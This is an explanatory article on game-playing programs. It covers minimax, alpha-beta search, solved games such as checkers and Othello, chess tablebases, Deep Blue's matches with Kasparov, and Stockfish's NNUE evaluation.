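# Game-playing AI from chess to Diplomacy: how it works, where it fails, and what it shows about capability

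## Games, game trees and the terms used to describe playing programs

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games against people or other programs. It is nearly as old as the general-purpose computer. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), described how a machine could choose its moves, at a time when no computer could yet play a full game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of Go, an East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. Programs have since beaten leading professionals at poker as well. Most of these programs combine looking ahead through possible moves with a way of judging a position without playing it out.

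### Positions, moves and information

A program treats a game as a set of states and the legal moves that turn one state into another. A state, or position, includes everything that affects what may legally happen next. For chess, Shannon lists the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (castling depends on it), the last move (some pawn captures depend on it) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (the rules allow a draw after fifty). Some states end the game, and programmers usually score the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

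In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a single number describes the outcome for both players. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances, is harder to describe this way because two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

Games also differ in what the players know. Chess and Go have perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position and every earlier move. Poker has imperfect information, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Backgammon involves chance but still has perfect information, because the dice hide nothing from either player. Simultaneous moves make information imperfect, because each player must commit before learning what the other has done. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2020) counts the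 video game StarCraft as a game of imperfect information both because players act at the same time and because each sees only part of the map.

When a two-player game has perfect information, no chance and a guaranteed end, every position has a definite result under correct play. Shannon took this from the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In any chess position, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The theorem does not establish which of the three applies. If the rules allowed players to pass, however, it would be easy to prove that White can at least draw from the starting position. White would play a winning first move if there were one and otherwise pass, leaving Black with the mirror image of a position that had no winning move. This proof does not identify any good moves.

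### The game tree and minimax

A game tree is the branching set of all positions reachable from a given position by legal moves. A line connects the starting position, called the root, to each position that one legal move can produce. Each of those positions is connected in the same way to the positions that the possible replies produce, and so on. The positions where the branches end are called leaves.

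Minimax is the procedure that carries values from the leaves back to the root, assuming that both players choose what is best for themselves. One player, Max, wants a high number, and the other, Min, wants a low one. In an example from Plaat, Max has three moves (labelled A, B and C here) and Min has three replies to each, which makes nine leaves.

| Max's move | Leaf values after Min's three replies | Value once Min has chosen |
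|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. Min would pick the reply worth 1 after A, 2 after B and 1 after C. Max therefore plays B, and the root is worth 2. A player who hoped for a mistake would choose A or C, because each has a leaf worth 6 and B does not. A player who averaged the replies would choose C, whose leaves average 4, while those of A and B average 3. Both players would end with 1 against a competent opponent.

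Deeper trees repeat the same step. A position where Max is to move takes the highest value among its successors, and a position where Min is to move takes the lowest. For two moves by each side Shannon wrote the rule as

max min max min f

where f is the value of a leaf and the four operations follow the order in which the players move. If the leaves are finished games, the value at the root is the exact result under perfect play. On paper, then, minimax is a complete method for playing perfect chess.

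### Why exhaustive search fails

The full game tree of chess has too many leaves for a program to examine. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures work out at around 10¹⁰⁶ years. Alpha-beta pruning, a technique for skipping branches that cannot change the value at the root, at best reduces the number of lines to its square root, 10⁶⁰, which is still far too many.

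Go is even larger. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the usual comparison of choices per turn and turns per game. Multiplying the choices across all the turns gives the number of possible lines of play.

| | Chess | Go on the full 19 × 19 board |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per turn | about 35 | about 250 |
| Turns per game, both players | about 80 | about 150 |
| Lines of play implied | about 3 × 10¹²³ | about 5 × 10³⁵⁹ |
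| Possible positions | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁷, depending on the estimate | about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

These exponents are rough. If an average game of Go lasts 211 turns, as some tabulations assume, the number of lines passes 10⁵⁰⁰.

There are far fewer positions than lines of play because different move orders often lead to the same position. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 5,478 legal positions but 255,168 possible games. In principle, a machine could store the right move for every position instead of searching the game tree, and Shannon considered such a dictionary for chess. He estimated that it would have about 10⁴³ entries, counting the arrangements of all 32 pieces and ignoring captures. Plaat uses a figure of 10⁴⁷.

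The number of legal positions in Go is known exactly. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² arrangements, according to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics. Only about 1.2% of these are legal, since every connected group of stones must touch an empty point. For comparison, the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist John Tromp finished the exact count of legal positions in January 2016, ten years after the approximate figure became known, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *John Tromp*. He doubted that anyone would do the same for chess, and said in Vice's *After 2500 Years a Chinese Gaming Mystery Is Solved* that researchers did not yet know even the order of magnitude.

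### Value functions, policies and self-play

Some games can be played perfectly even when their game trees are very large. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and under the usual rules whoever takes the last match wins. A player can judge a position by writing the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win. A machine using this rule needs to look only one move ahead, however large the piles are.

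Chess has no known rule of this kind, so programs use a value function, which takes a position and estimates the expected result of the game from there. Shannon's version gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracted Black's total from White's, and made small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of legal moves. Winning a knight for two pawns is worth +1 on this scale. Shannon offered the weights only as an illustration. Later programs learn their value functions from data, and many express the estimate as a chance of winning.

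Search means examining future positions during play, before the program chooses a move. It compensates for weaknesses in the value function. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting pieces makes White look a queen ahead, but searching one more move corrects the mistake. The value function in turn lets the search stop long before the end of the game. Plaat calls this pairing the search-eval architecture and traces it from the paper designs of Shannon and Alan Turing to Deep Blue. It worked badly for Go for decades, partly because the game tree is so large. Also, all stones in Go have the same worth and the result depends on which groups survive, so programs, according to SMARTmania, could not tell well whether they were winning.

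A policy is a rule or network that assigns a probability to each available move. Game theorists call much the same thing a "strategy". Shannon gave two deliberately bad examples, one that always plays the first move on a numbered list of legal moves and one that picks a legal move at random. The first is a pure strategy, because it always makes the same choice in the same position, and the second is a mixed strategy, because it involves chance. A good policy reduces the work of a search by identifying the few moves worth examining.

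Programs can learn both functions through self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing copies of itself. An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed around 1992. Its neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, started with random settings, so it played at random at first. After each move, Tesauro's method adjusted the network to bring its estimates for successive positions closer together. Plaat reports that self-play alone brought the program to the level of an intermediate human player, and that it became world-class once Tesauro added a simple search. Minimax also chooses moves for both sides, but it isn't self-play in this sense because doing so doesn't change the program.

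### Equilibrium and exploitability

In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, an opponent can exploit a predictable player, which is not a problem in the minimax example above. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, someone who always plays rock loses a point every round to an opponent who notices. Someone who picks at random, playing each option a third of the time, breaks even on average against anybody.

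Two players who both do this are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. It may still win less than another strategy would. Against an opponent who always plays rock, for example, the random player only breaks even on average, while playing paper would win every round. The guarantee does not hold with three or more players, because two opponents who change their play together can hurt a third player.

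Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is the amount the strategy loses, relative to equilibrium, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, and so gains an average of 0.25 points per round. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

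Perfect minimax play in chess or Go would have an exploitability of zero. Actual programs rely on estimates and have no such guarantee, even when no human can beat them. "Superhuman" means able to beat the strongest human players under stated match conditions, which guarantees nothing about the worst case. People confused strong play with perfect play long before computers. Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess "automaton" must conceal a human player, partly because it sometimes lost. He assumed that a machine able to win at all could as easily be built to win every time. There was a person inside, but Shannon pointed out that Poe's argument did not prove it.

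### Elo ratings

Most comparisons of strength use the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by d points, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A gap of 100 points gives 0.64, so the stronger player should collect about 64 points from 100 games. A gap of 400 gives 10/11, or about 91 points from 100 games. The formula does not separate wins from draws: a score of 64 could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

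After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so beating a much weaker opponent raises it very little. Plaat puts a chess beginner at about 800, a middling player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. By the formula, the middling player should score about one point in 100 games against the professional. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within a pool of players connected by their results, so a rating of 2400 in chess cannot be compared with a rating of 2400 in Go.

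### Why researchers chose games

Shannon admitted that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but he wanted to use it as a way into other problems, including routing telephone calls, translating languages, making logical deductions and orchestrating a melody. Chess suited this purpose because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, its discrete steps fit a digital computer, and people generally believe that good play requires thinking. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod compared chess to the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which geneticists study because it breeds quickly and they hope to learn about heredity in general.

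Games still attract researchers for much the same practical reasons. A game ends with a result that nobody disputes. A program can easily play millions of games, which makes self-play possible. Few activities outside games have such clear rules and automatic scoring. Human champions also provide a standard that the public understands.

This last attraction also makes results hard to interpret. Plaat observes that when a machine does something that a person would have to be very clever to do, we tend to assume it will do well in other areas too, because a person would. But Deep Blue could not read a contract or learn another game, as a human grandmaster can. Shannon expected that a successful chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow the meaning of "thinking", and many people have since narrowed it.

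When a program beats champions at a game, its method may be useful elsewhere even if the program itself is not. A chess value function that awards points for a queen is useless in checkers, which has no queens. Yet search combined with a value function produced champion-level programs in chess, checkers and Othello, though programmers had to supply new knowledge for each game. A method can therefore work for more games than any program built with it, at least among board games whose rules the programmer can write down in full.

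## Games that have been solved exactly

Solving a game means proving how it ends when neither player makes a mistake. Chess has far too many lines of play for a program to search them all, but smaller games can be solved, often without examining most of the game tree. Some proofs cover only the starting position, while others cover every position that can arise.

### Ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions

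An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position but no way of achieving it. Hex is the usual example. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides, and the game cannot end in a draw. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as though moving second. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but this argument does not show what it is, and nobody knows one for large boards.

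A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the start against any opponent, using a realistic amount of computing. Checkers has a weak solution. A strong solution gives the result of every position that legal moves can produce, including those that only arise after blunders by both players. Tic-tac-toe and Awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a board, have strong solutions.

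Strong solutions require far more computing resources. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes an intermediate kind of solution, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player has made no mistakes. Takizawa completed one for Othello on a 6 × 6 board, but when he tried to list every reachable position on the same board, he ran out of storage after four trillion. These terms all apply to games of perfect information. Researchers have nearly solved limit hold'em poker in a different sense, by finding a strategy that even the best opponent could barely exploit.

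### Retrograde analysis

Programs usually build strong solutions by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games. In chess, the program takes one set of pieces at a time, such as king and queen against king.

1. It lists every legal arrangement of those pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Ignoring mirror images and rotations, king and queen against king has about 37,000 arrangements.
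2. It labels each checkmate as lost for the player to move, and each stalemate as a draw.
3. It labels a position won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It labels a position lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no new labels appear. Whatever remains is a draw, because neither player can force checkmate.

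Suppose Black is to move with the king on c8, and White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7. Black's only legal moves are to b8 and d8. White can answer the first with checkmate on b7 and the second with checkmate on d7, so the program has already labelled both resulting positions as won for White. It now labels the original position as lost for Black. On the next pass, it labels every position from which White can reach this one as won for White. If the program also records the number of the pass, it can work out how many moves the win takes.

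Captures and pawn promotions change which pieces are on the board, so the program must first finish the tables for the resulting sets of pieces. It combines values by the same rule as minimax, but labels each position only once, however many lines of play lead to it. The drawback is that it needs room to store every position.

### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four discs wins. James Allen solved it on 1 October 1988, and Victor Allis did so independently on 16 October. The first player can force a win.

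To solve Connect Four, Allis combined search with rules that settle some positions without searching them. One rule relies on each column having an even number of squares. From an empty board, a player who always replies in the column the opponent has just used will get every square in the second, fourth and sixth rows. The opponent can then make a line of four only horizontally, in the first, third or fifth row. John Tromp produced a strong solution in 1995, and in 2025 Markus Böck computed a complete table of wins, draws and losses on consumer hardware.

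### Checkers

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proves that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw with perfect play. People had claimed much earlier that the game was solved. In 1963 a learning program by Arthur Samuel won a single game against a capable player, and people exaggerated the result as they retold it.

The team worked from both ends of the game. They used retrograde analysis to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into databases totaling 237 gigabytes. These cover only about one checkers position in 13 million. But players must capture whenever they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and most lines of play soon reach a position in the databases.

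A program called the manager built a proof tree from the starting position and sent unsettled positions to other programs. Chinook, the team's checkers player, ran an alpha-beta search on each one for about 15 seconds. If that did not settle the position, a second program spent about 100 seconds on proof-number search, which always works next on the position that seems easiest to settle. The manager first built a rough version of the proof by treating any position with a sufficiently lopsided Chinook score as won or lost. It then raised the threshold step by step until only proven results counted.

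The checkers proof did not need an exact value for most positions. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. For the opening move 09-13, the team proved that one White reply, 22-17, leads to a draw. For each of the other six replies, they needed to show only that Black can at least draw, since White then gains nothing by choosing it over 22-17. For Black's six other opening moves, they needed to show only that Black cannot win. They had to work through 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

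The stored tree has about 10⁷ positions, each backed by a search of about 10⁷ more, so the forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* describes dozens of computers running day and night for 18 years, but those years include a long break. The team began in 1989, finished the eight-piece databases in 1996 and stopped because the rest was too hard for the computers of the day. When they resumed in 2001, new computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. They completed the ten-piece databases in 2005.

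Schaeffer and colleagues checked their data for consistency, and other researchers independently verified parts of the work. Schaeffer's team also argues that a single wrong value 40 moves from the start would almost certainly not change the final result. This argument is reasonable for an isolated hardware fault, because the error would have to matter at every step back to the starting position. It is weaker for a programming mistake, which could corrupt many positions at once.

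### The claim that Othello is a draw

Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game has around 10²⁸ positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) reports a weak solution showing that perfect play leads to a draw, as expert players already believed.

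He began with all 2,958,551 distinct positions that have 50 empty squares, which arise after ten moves. Edax, an existing Othello program, estimated the result of each. He then chose 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw. To test each prediction, his program looked ahead to positions with 36 empty squares, estimated their values, and selected the ones needed for a proof. Edax then searched those to the end of the game. When an estimate was wrong, the program corrected it and looked for more positions to solve.

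This process solved about 1.5 billion positions and searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would need more than a thousand years to do the same. He used his employer's supercomputer and released the code and raw results.

The claim is plausible but has had little outside checking. Computational Complexity's blog post *Othello. Solved* (2023), published the following month, noted that nobody had refereed or independently verified it, as did Yamana's Japanese explainer *Let's Settle "Othello Is Solved" in Black and White* (2024). No refereed version or independent repeat of the whole computation seems to have appeared since.

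An expert reviewed part of the method in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023). One reader worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might have left in shortcuts that skip good moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, inspected the modified code and approved it. He found that the changes affected only the shallow preliminary searches, while the final search still ran to the end of the game within the required bounds. He had also tested the original endgame solver on thousands of positions. These checks make a basic flaw in the solver unlikely, but they do not verify the 1.5 billion results themselves.

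### Chess tablebases

Retrograde analysis has produced chess tablebases, which give the exact result of every position with few enough pieces, counting the kings, when neither side can still castle. Researchers had covered positions with up to six pieces by 2005. A Moscow team finished most seven-piece endings in 2012, in tables of about 140 terabytes that record the distance to checkmate.

The first complete seven-piece set, called Syzygy, followed in August 2018. It covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes and records the distance to the next capture or pawn move instead. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes how Bojun Guo generated it in five months on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads at once.

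Some forced wins take hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* puts the seven-piece record at 549 moves to checkmate. Lichess reports a maximum of 517 moves by each side (1,034 half-moves) because its tables do not count all the way to mate. Marc Bourzutschky examined the eight-piece endings without pawns and found a maximum of 584 moves, though many people had expected the eight-piece record to pass 1,000. According to a note quoted on TalkChess, a computer chess forum, his figure counts the moves to checkmate or to a won seven-piece ending, so 517 is a fairer comparison than 549.

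A full eight-piece set would cover about 38 quadrillion positions and take up an estimated two petabytes. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set that Bourzutschky computed and the chess site published in February 2026. It takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) and contains the positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn oppose each other. These are about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimated that they include about half of the eight-piece endings in real games.

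Tablebases showed that some endings experts had considered drawn were wins. In 1977 Ken Thompson used a tablebase to defend with king and rook against the grandmaster Walter Browne, who had king and queen. Browne's position was a theoretical win, but he failed to win it within fifty moves on his first attempt and only just succeeded on his second. Tablebases also showed that some wins take longer than the fifty-move draw rule allows. Chess authorities first made exceptions for these endings, then dropped the exceptions as even longer cases turned up.

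Early chess programs played endings badly too, and programmers added rules of thumb, such as moving the king towards the centre. Modern engines need much less help. The TalkChess forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* reports a test of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and a copy of it with six-piece tablebases. The version without tablebases scored 49.82%, a difference of about one Elo point, within the margin of error. Either Stockfish already handles these endings well enough in practice, or the time it spends reading the tables cancels the benefit. The test does not show that Stockfish plays these endings perfectly. A win that takes 500 moves is far beyond what an engine can search during a game, which is one reason tablebases make a good yardstick.

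### Proof, strong play and the limits of solving

A proof can guarantee a result against every possible opponent, which a record of wins cannot do. Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player in history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992 and withdrew from their 1994 rematch because of illness, so the rematch didn't settle which was better. A program using the 2007 proof is sure of at least a draw even against Tinsley at his best, but the proof doesn't establish that the Chinook of 1994 was the stronger player.

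A perfect player may also be poor at beating weaker ones. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the checkers proof tree may not show how to win, and Takizawa gives no guarantee that his Othello program will punish a blunder. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally correct, even if one is much harder for the opponent to answer. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) dealt with this by ranking the draws in Nine Men's Morris, an old board game that is drawn with perfect play. The program steered towards draws in which it would have six stones against three, and its opponents almost always made a mistake before the game got that far.

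Solving chess or Go would take far more computing than any of these projects.

| Game | Positions | Exact results so far | Outcome with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | about 10¹⁴ | weak solution in 1988, strong in 1995 | first player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | weak solution in 2007 | draw |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | weak solution claimed in 2023 | draw, if the claim holds |
| Chess | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁷ | all positions with up to seven pieces, some with eight | unknown |
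| Go (19 × 19) | about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | small boards only, such as 5 × 5 | unknown |

The forward search for checkers covered about 10¹⁴ of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the search for Othello covered about 10¹⁸ of 10²⁸. In both cases the exponent was about a third smaller than for the full game. If chess allowed a similar saving, which is only a guess from two games, a proof would still need to search at least 10²⁸ positions, ten billion times as many as for Othello. The saving may well be smaller in chess, because it has no forced captures to clear the board and no fixed limit like Othello's 60 squares to fill. Takizawa thinks chess could be the next major game to be weakly solved, but probably not without theoretical breakthroughs. For Go, the same saving would leave about 10¹¹³ positions, which is too many to search.

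## Chess engines from Deep Blue to Stockfish

Chess programs, or engines, combine search with a value function, which chess programmers call an evaluation. Deep Blue used a search method called alpha-beta in 1997, and Stockfish uses it today. The evaluation has changed much more. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's evaluation by hand, while a small neural network computes Stockfish's.

### Alpha-beta pruning

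Alpha-beta pruning finds the same value as minimax but skips branches that cannot affect it. The nine-leaf tree used to explain minimax can also illustrate pruning. In that tree, Max chooses A, B or C, and Min then picks one of three replies.

1. The program examines the leaves after A, which are worth 6, 1 and 2. Min would choose 1, so Max is sure of at least 1.
2. It examines the leaves after B, worth 3, 4 and 2. Min would choose 2, so Max is now sure of at least 2.
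3. It examines the first leaf after C, which is worth 1. Min can hold Max to 1 or less there, so C is worse than B. The program skips the last two leaves.

This way the program evaluates seven leaves instead of nine. In deeper trees it tracks two numbers: alpha, the result Max is already sure of, and beta, the result Min is already sure of. It abandons a position as soon as its value is certain to fall outside that range.

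The number of leaves the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it starts with B and always looks at Min's best reply first, it examines all three leaves after B but only one each after A and C, five in total. If it takes A, then C, then B, and leaves Min's best reply until last each time, it examines all nine.

Minimax examines b^d leaves when every position has b moves and the search is d half-moves deep. Proving that the root is worth v takes fewer. One part of the proof shows that Max can get at least v, which requires one good move in each of Max's positions and every reply in each of Min's. Only half the levels branch, so this part takes b^(d/2) leaves when d is even. The other part shows that Min can keep Max from getting more than v, and it takes the same number. The two parts share one leaf, so the total is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which is 5 for the small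 tree (b = 3, d = 2). For chess, with 35 moves per position and four moves by each side, the number of leaves falls from about 2.3 trillion to about 3 million. A program with good move ordering can therefore search nearly twice as deep as plain minimax in the same time.

Engines have to guess the best order in which to search moves, because ordering them perfectly would require already knowing the best ones. They usually give priority to captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones and to moves that worked well in similar positions nearby in the search tree.

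### Refinements to the search

Iterative deepening gives the engine better guesses about which move to try first. The engine searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that looked best in the previous search. If each extra half-move multiplies the work by six, roughly the square root of 35, all the earlier searches together add only about 20% to the work of the last one. The engine also has a move ready whenever its time runs out.

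A transposition table saves work when different move orders lead to the same position, as 1.d4 d5 2.c4 and 1.c4 d5 2.d4 do. The table stores positions the engine has already searched, along with the value, search depth and best move for each. When a position comes up again, the engine can reuse the value if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise, it can still try the stored move first.

Stopping every line at a fixed depth causes mistakes when the last move is a capture and the opponent can recapture. Quiescence search therefore continues past that depth, mostly with captures, until the position is quiet. The player to move can also decline to capture and accept the current evaluation, since the rules rarely force a capture.

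Engines also discard or shorten lines that merely look unpromising. In null-move pruning, the engine lets one side pass, which the rules forbid, and runs a shallower search. If that side's position is still good enough to cause an alpha-beta cutoff, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and stops searching the line. The assumption fails in zugzwang, when a player would be better off not moving, so engines restrict the technique in endings where zugzwang is common. With late move reductions, the engine searches moves late in the ordering less deeply, then repeats the search at full depth for any that turn out better than expected. Unlike alpha-beta itself, these shortcuts can miss a good move, but programmers keep them because, on average, searching deeper wins more games than the mistakes lose.

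### Deep Blue and the matches with Kasparov

Deep Blue grew out of a student project by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built special hardware for chess because general-purpose computers were too slow. His early machine ChipTest examined 50,000 positions per second, or 9 million in a typical three-minute turn, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (BYTE, July 1997). ChipTest beat many other programs but was far below world-championship strength. By 1997, Deep Blue was 4,000 times as fast.

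The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, which generated moves, evaluated positions and searched the last few half-moves of each line. Ordinary processors searched the upper part of the tree and distributed the work. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives a speed of 2 to 2.5 million positions per second for each chip, so together they could in theory have exceeded 900 million. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives a working speed of 200 million. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors because the result of one branch often determines whether another needs searching.

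Deep Blue's evaluation function used about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file or a weakness in front of the king. The team set most of the weights by hand, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin and other grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which the machine could play from without searching. Outside the book, it could use statistics from a database of 700,000 master games.

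Kasparov won the 1996 match 4–2 after losing the first game. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in only 19 moves. He had resigned the second game in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn. A draw there would have tied the match if the other results had stayed the same. Kasparov suggested that a human had helped the machine, but no evidence emerged. IBM declined another match and retired Deep Blue.

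Faster hardware probably does not explain the whole improvement between the matches. HackerNoon's *Machines That Play Deep Blue* gives a speed of 50 to 100 million positions per second for 1996, so the 1997 machine was two to four times as fast. If each half-move multiplies the work by six, the extra speed adds less than one half-move of search depth. The engineers had also added features to the evaluation and improved the opening preparation. Kasparov's nerves may have mattered too, and so may chance, since six games are too few to show which of two similar players is stronger.

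### What observers concluded about intelligence

Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of positions every second, while a grandmaster considers a few carefully and recognizes familiar patterns. Its design therefore gives little support to IBM's presentation of the victory as the start of a future in which computers "could simulate human thinking". According to HackerNoon, many AI researchers were disappointed because they had hoped that a general method of reasoning would win, not a fast machine that did nothing but play chess. Plaat describes how the field then turned to Go.

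Brute force only partly explains Deep Blue's success. The increase in speed from ChipTest to Deep Blue adds only four or five half-moves of search depth at the same rate of growth, and human experts supplied much of the chess knowledge that made the extra depth useful. The result showed that a machine could reach championship level by combining fast search with this knowledge, without the abilities a person would use to get there.

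Special chips soon became unnecessary for beating the world champion. Hsu thought a redesigned chip, searching about 30 million positions per second, might let a desktop computer do it. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a personal computer with ordinary processors. Better pruning made up for much of their slower speed.

### How NNUE evaluates a position

Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, used a hand-written evaluation function until 2020, when it adopted an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). Yu Nasu had introduced this design for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Using it in chess required training a new network.

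The 2020 network has about 41,000 inputs for each side. Each input is on or off and stands for one combination of the king's square, another piece's type and colour, and that piece's square. For example, one input is on when White has a king on e1 and a knight on g1. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so nearly all the inputs are off.

Each input has its own list of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the lists of all the inputs that are on. When the knight moves from g1 to f3, only two of White's inputs change, so the engine can correct the old sums:

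new sums = old sums − weights(king e1, knight g1) + weights(king e1, knight f3)

For a capture, the engine subtracts one more list. When a king moves, nearly all the inputs for that side change, so the engine must recalculate that side's sums. It keeps a second set of 256 sums from Black's point of view and updates it in the same way. The knight move therefore takes about 1,000 additions and subtractions in total, compared with up to 15,000 if the engine started from scratch.

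The remaining layers are small, turning the 512 sums into 32 numbers, then another 32, then a single score. This takes about 17,000 multiplications, but the numbers are small integers, and an ordinary processor can multiply dozens of them with one instruction. The design suits alpha-beta because the search moves through the tree one move at a time, so each position differs only slightly from the one before.

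### Stockfish's adoption of NNUE and its later development

The developers trained the first networks on millions of positions, each paired with the engine's evaluation after a search of moderate depth. The networks learned to estimate that evaluation from the position alone, without the search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how the team added the neural network evaluation on 6 August 2020 and tested it against the old one.

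| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Gain with NNUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one processor thread | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 Elo |
| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 Elo |

NNUE scored about 63% in both tests, each with a margin of error of about 2 Elo points. Its more accurate evaluation of positions more than made up for the loss of speed. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined more than 50 million positions per second, half as many as before.

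Later in August the engine became a hybrid. *Stockfish NNUE* explains that the hybrid used the network when material was fairly balanced and the faster hand-written evaluation elsewhere. In 2024 the Stockfish team removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 and added a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to decide.

Stockfish 18 came out in January 2026. Its network has extra inputs for which pieces are under threat, and its search adjusts evaluations based on errors it finds as it searches. The Stockfish team says the engine can examine over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware and is stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers. That speed is two and a half times Deep Blue's, so speed can explain little of the difference in strength between them.

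Stockfish 19 followed later in the year. The team dropped the second network, because it had played some positions poorly, and added inputs for pairs of pawns. In the team's own tests, the new version gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice, swapping colours between games.

### Stockfish against Leela Chess Zero

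Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play. Leela evaluates positions with a much larger network than Stockfish's and uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta to choose which lines to extend, so it examines far fewer positions. In AlphaZero's 2018 tests, it searched about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million. Leela's speed varies with the network and the hardware, but the gap remains very large.

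The two engines also run on different hardware. A large network runs best on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of similar calculations at once, so Leela collects positions and evaluates them in batches. In one recent championship, it was set to use batches of 160. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) because its network needs so little computation that sending each position to a GPU and waiting for the answer would take longer than the evaluation itself.

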